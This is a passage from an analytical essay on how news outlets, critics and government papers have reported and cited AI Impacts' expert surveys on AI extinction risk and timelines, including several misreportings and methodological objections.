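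- IFLScience called 5% the "mean" prediction. It was the median, and the mean was about three times as high.
- Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* said that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance", which loses everyone who gave a higher number.

A 2025 headline in The Times, which Grace's media page lists as "Experts predict AI will lead to the extinction of humanity", is further from the data than any of these. It would be wrong as a description of AI Impacts' respondents, because "will" implies that they think extinction is more likely than not. The median respondent gave a 5% chance, and by Sundin's count only 9% of those who answered the five-outcome question in 2022 put the chance at 50% or more. Some experts do predict extinction, such as the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the chance at 99.99%.

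David Wallace-Wells (2025) used the survey to recall the mood of early 2023 in *We're already living in the post-A.I. future*, a New York Times newsletter arguing that AI probably won't remake the world. He wrote that between a third and a half of top AI researchers had seen at least a 10% chance of extinction or something as bad. That range is about right for the 2023 survey, but he placed the survey's publication at the time ChatGPT was reaching 100 million monthly users, months before Grace's team ran it.

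### Is the extinction figure worth reporting?

Some critics object to the figure itself, however accurately it is reported. Several spoke to Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, soon after the January 2024 headlines. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He complained that it invites speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do, or when. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some of them require respondents to assume HLMI will exist, and he doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

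Dietterich's point about the assumption is fair for the five-outcome question, but it doesn't apply to the other extinction questions, which don't mention HLMI and had medians at least as high. In AI Impacts' 2025 reply, Grace largely concedes the point about vagueness, acknowledging that nobody knows how much of the 5% is literal extinction and how much is disempowerment or some other catastrophe. Some respondents wrote in other risks, and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. Grace accepts that it can therefore mislead to shorten the result to "risk of extinction", as almost every headline about the survey has done.

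Grace still defends asking AI researchers about extinction risk. She argues that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even rough guesses refute that. Governments also have to act on somebody's guess, whether or not anyone writes it down. This is a good argument for running the survey, but it gives no reason to trust 5% over 2% or 15%. Grace doesn't claim otherwise, and says such rough numbers are more a reason for closer analysis than for acting on the exact figures.

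Non-response bias is harder to judge, and Dietterich is an example of it. It is somewhat reassuring that the median was 5% among people who had barely thought about the subject, and that only 10.3% of respondents called it a particular interest. Grace also reports that about 15% of people who opened the questions left without answering any, and that they could see at most three pages, only the third of which mentioned extinction. But none of this measures how many skeptics refuse on principle. In 2024 the group sent a link to people who declined so that they could explain why. Twelve replied, and two cited consequences they wanted to prevent, such as advocacy for slowing AI down.

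A rough calculation shows how much such refusals could matter. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents decline because of their opinions. Suppose that all of them would have answered 0%, and that other non-respondents resemble respondents. The refusers would then be 10% of the 85% who did not reply, or 8.5% of everyone invited, and the true median would lie at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received:

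(50 − 8.5) / (100 − 8.5) ≈ 45%

Grace says the answer at the 45th percentile of the extinction questions was still 5%. The median therefore stays at 5% under this test, but the 10% is little better than a guess, and a much larger group of refusers would lower the median. Grace says the team could learn more by paying some people well over $50 and seeing whether their answers differ.

Another objection is that people unused to small probabilities may write 5% when they mean something tiny. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, one group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that many respondents gave 10% or more,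 and that it would be odd if they all meant something tiny. Finally, she says that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. The first two replies are persuasive, but the third is weaker because people who already find the risk plausible are more likely to spend time on it.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized AI Impacts for not inviting authors from the main AI ethics conferences to take its surveys. Grace defends the chosen venues as the leading ones in machine learning, but that does not really answer Mitchell's point that ethics researchers study AI too.

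Weiss-Blatt and others suspect that funders who worry about extinction shaped the questions. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. She says that to reduce bias, the team spends much of the money on paying respondents. She also notes that half of the respondents read about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Her answer deals with crude bias, but it can't rule out that people who already fear extinction, as Grace does, choose to ask about it more than others would.

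### The essay on slowing down AI

The press has also covered an essay by Grace. In "Let's think about slowing down AI", from the end of 2022, she argues that people who fear advanced AI are too quick to dismiss the option of slowing it down. AI Impacts lists two articles that discuss the essay, Sigal Samuel's "The case for slowing down AI" in Vox and Klein's column. Samuel also interviewed Grace and cited the survey, so AI Impacts lists the Vox article three times.

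Klein quoted Grace mocking the view that developers could build "a god-machine" but never coordinate to slow down. He concluded that humanity must either adapt faster or make a collective, enforceable decision to slow the technology. Klein introduced Grace only as "an A.I. safety researcher" and did not say that she ran the survey he had quoted earlier. Readers would have assumed that the alarming number and the case for slowing down came from independent sources.

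### The extinction warnings of September 2026

The survey featured little in the biggest burst of media coverage of AI extinction risk so far. The coverage began with a post, viewed more than 110 million times, in which Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. FOX LA's *AI could wipe out humanity in a decade, researcher warns* led with that estimate, and a reporter on a public television program carried by TPT used it to show that Coxon was not alone.

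Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* put Hubinger's number beside those of Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%), Elon Musk (as high as 20%) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (25% that things go "really, really badly"). It does not mention AI Impacts, but it compares the situation to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before takeoff. The 2023 comparison also used an airplane and a 10% risk, but it cited half the engineers rather than one named insider. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted AI Impacts' co-founder, Paul Christiano, as an individual, warning that "most people could die".

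A named person at a leading company makes a better story than a median, and the newest survey results were almost three years old. But the individual estimates are not better evidence. Hinton called such numbers "a wild guess", which is close to what Dietterich had said about the survey, and a handful of prominent people cannot show what the rest of the field believes. Fortune (2026) instead criticized Coxon for offering no e-mails, screenshots or specific incidents as evidence. Scribner's (2026) explainer for Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, included a group estimate beside the individual ones. It came from a newer survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%.

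## What do governments, think tanks and books cite it for?

Newspapers made AI Impacts famous for its extinction figures, but the official papers that cite its surveys use them mainly for timeline forecasts. A United Nations paper instead uses its research on computing power. Only three of the 69 entries on AI Impacts' citation list were written for a government, a parliament or an international body, and all three carry a notice that they do not necessarily represent the institution's position.

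### A reason to take AGI seriously

*Artificial Intelligence diplomacy* (Franke, 2021), a study for a European Parliament committee, discusses six ways AI could change the balance of power between countries. The last is the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Ulrike Franke, an analyst at the European Council on Foreign Relations, asks readers not to dismiss AGI as science fiction, mainly because OpenAI aims to build it and because machine-learning researchers in a large survey gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at all tasks in 45 years. The 45-year figure is the 2016 survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the study reports it correctly.

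Franke quotes another survey as finding a one-in-three chance that the outcome will be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, and the next footnote attributes the quotation to Grace and colleagues. The words come from the earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, which Franke cites in the preceding note, so the two notes were probably swapped. Anyone who relied on them would credit AI Impacts with a figure it did not produce.

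Franke's five key recommendations include setting up a European security commission on AI, working closely with the United States and encouraging EU countries to publish military AI strategies. None of the five concerns AGI. Franke considers the most likely AGI danger to be that a state attacks first because it believes a rival is close to AGI, and a rumor would be enough to cause that. A date 45 years away helps to justify discussing AGI at all, but it doesn't support the idea that AGI is imminent.

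### Figures used as inputs

*Conceptualizing future scenarios of artificial intelligence* (Roehrl, 2022) uses AI Impacts more heavily. Richard Roehrl, who works at the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, wrote the brief for a UN forum on science and technology. It counts "AI servants", each being enough computer hardware to match one human brain.

Roehrl starts from AI Impacts' estimate that the world had 850,000 petaflops of computing capacity around 2015. (One petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.) Roehrl divides this by 20 petaflops per brain to get about 43,000 AI servants. Extending recent growth gives 7.7 billion in 2030, almost one per person, and 25 trillion in 2040.

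Roehrl takes the figure of 20 petaflops per brain from the futurist Ray Kurzweil and from Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler, not from AI Impacts. Roehrl cites AI Impacts in a footnote, as the source of a literature survey in which estimates for the brain range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> operations per second. Roehrl calls the number "highly uncertain" but keeps 20 petaflops because it looks reasonable for typical AI tasks.

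That footnote matters, as the table shows by combining Roehrl's capacity figure and growth rate with each end of the range for the brain.

| Operations per second in one brain | Brain equivalents in 2015 | About one AI servant per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>12</sup> (lowest estimate) | 850 million | 2018 |
| 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> (Roehrl's choice) | 43,000 | 2030 |
| 10<sup>28</sup> (highest estimate) | Less than a ten-millionth of one brain | 2063 |

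Roehrl's margins of error, such as 43,000 ± 32,000, cover only the uncertainty about how much computing the world has, not the far larger uncertainty about the brain.

Roehrl recommends that researchers who model the future use this framework to build four AI scenarios and work out what each would mean for sustainable development. The recommendation therefore draws on an AI Impacts estimate. A different estimate would change the number of AI servants but probably not the recommendation, because the scenarios differ mainly in how widely countries share AI and how much they cooperate.

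AI Impacts lists *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, among the works that cite its research on the price of computing. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser asked how long the largest AI training runs could keep growing, given that the computing power they used had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They calculated that, at constant prices, a record-setting model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026.

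They then repeated the calculation with falling prices. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every four years, the date moved to November 2026, and if it did so every two years, to May 2027. Even the faster fall in prices delayed the date by only eleven months, so the choice of price data hardly matters. Nor does it affect their main recommendation, that governments should put more effort into attracting and training researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power.

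### Books and campaigns

AI Impacts also lists two books. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds*, about AI and power between states, is listed under the 2016 survey. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy run by software copies of human brains, is listed under the group's work on expert predictions. It came out in 2016, before AI Impacts published any survey results of its own, so it can only have drawn on the group's earlier material.

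The list's entries for the 2022 survey include a Centre for the Governance of AI review of risk-assessment methods and an open letter urging an international AI treaty. A survey figure could help explain why an AI company should assess its risks, but not which method it should use.

The list gives no page, quotation or claim for any of these entries, so they are leads to follow up and prove little by themselves. It also misspells Lohn's surname as "John" and omits a second UK government paper that cites two of the surveys.

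### The UK government's two papers

The most prominent official document to cite AI Impacts is the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit that November. The online edition, *Frontier AI*, includes the citation in a discussion of whether AI agents could soon do most economically valuable work better than human experts. It first reports that several leading companies believe they may build such systems this decade. It then reports that in some surveys the median researcher saw a "greater than 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035", while acknowledging that the surveys have critics.

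The footnote names the 2016 and 2022 surveys and Zhang and colleagues' follow-up to the 2016 survey. It mentions that critics objected to the 2022 survey's 17% response rate. It also lists 406 respondents for the 2016 survey, where Grace and colleagues reported 352.

The claim is cautious, since the aggregate forecast in AI Impacts' survey that same autumn reached 10% in 2027, eight years before the date in the government's paper. Officials balance the claim by writing that many researchers, if not most, do not expect AI to match people within twenty years. They cite other sources for this, although they could have cited AI Impacts' 2022 survey, whose forecast reached 50% only after 37 years.

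Elsewhere in the paper, officials use the survey as evidence that such forecasts are unreliable, which is almost the opposite of using it as evidence about 2035. They write that AI progress has far exceeded expert predictions in many areas and fallen short in others, and they cite a 2023 scoring of the 2016 survey's forecasts. The two uses are compatible, because a poor forecasting record is a good reason to prepare for a wide range of dates.

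On losing control of AI, the paper cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, described as "the two most highly cited computer scientists of all time". It also quotes the 2023 statement published by the Center for AI Safety, which compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. It does not use the survey there, although a newspaper would have quoted the survey's extinction figure.

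The UK Government Office for Science was more skeptical of surveys in a companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The paper cites AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys in a series going back to the 1970s, then warns that such surveys can have small samples, poor design and selection bias. It cites an essay by Melanie Mitchell on the disputed 10% figure from the 2022 survey as the source for this warning.

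The office reports that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. The experts it consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. The office wrote five scenarios for 2030, a kind of planning that needs no agreed date, and did not try to choose between the estimates. The scenarios include one in which a developer has just built an AGI and another in which AI disappoints.

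The annex also prints the scale that British intelligence analysts use to put probabilities into words. A chance of 5% or less is "remote", and a chance of 10% to 20% is "highly unlikely". The median answers in AI Impacts' survey had alarmed newspaper readers, but officials could have used this scale to report them accurately and make them sound reassuring. Depending on the question, the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment would be "remote" or "highly unlikely". The office does write that many experts see an existential threat from AI as "highly unlikely", but it doesn't cite the survey for this.

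### Would the UK have decided differently without it?

The footnotes show that officials knew of the survey and its critics and still thought it worth citing. This matters somewhat because, as the annex warns, many of those who claim AGI is imminent have a commercial interest in it. A survey of published researchers is a partial check on those claims, though some respondents also work for AI companies.

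Showing that the survey affected a decision would take much more evidence. The government had called the summit before it published the paper, which counts against such an effect. Officials also state their conclusion at the start, writing that "the UK government believes more research into AI risk is needed" and that the paper's purpose is to explain why. The survey may have helped them reach that conclusion earlier, but the paper can't show that, and they may have cited the survey only because they needed a source.

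Officials could have made the 10% claim without any survey, because they also support it with forecasts based on computing costs and the growth of AI research, some of which also give more than 10% by 2035. They could have made the case for research without one too, because they conclude that the risks need more study "regardless of likelihood". The annex sets a similarly low bar, finding "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat. Neither conclusion would have had to change if the median respondent had put the risk at 1% or 20%.

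The survey could still have had influence that citations don't show. Newspapers quoted it throughout the spring of 2023, and AI Impacts' list includes a Telegraph article about the experts helping Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, with his AI policy. An adviser could have read that many AI researchers were worried, taken the risk more seriously, and later cited Hinton because ministers had heard of him. Drafts, minutes or the adviser's own account could show whether this happened.

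People connected with AI Impacts can also have influence unrelated to its research. Paul Christiano, its co-founder, was one of eight experts who commented on the discussion paper. Four of the paper's footnotes cite tests of AI agents by ARC Evals (now METR), then part of a research center Christiano had founded. The paper uses these tests to support claims about what AI systems could already do, which were more immediately useful to officials than a forecast for 2035. Bengio was on the same panel, and the annex thanks Hinton among its contributors but names nobody from AI Impacts.

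American politicians also tend to rely on well-known scientists. Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the most prominent critics of the AI industry in Congress, quoted Hinton and Bengio in 2026. One advantage of citing scientists rather than a survey median is that they can testify and answer questions about what they meant.

The Center for AI Safety is a clearer example of influence on policy because it helped draft a bill, California's SB 1047. The bill would have required safety testing of the most advanced AI models and made their developers liable for some harms, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.
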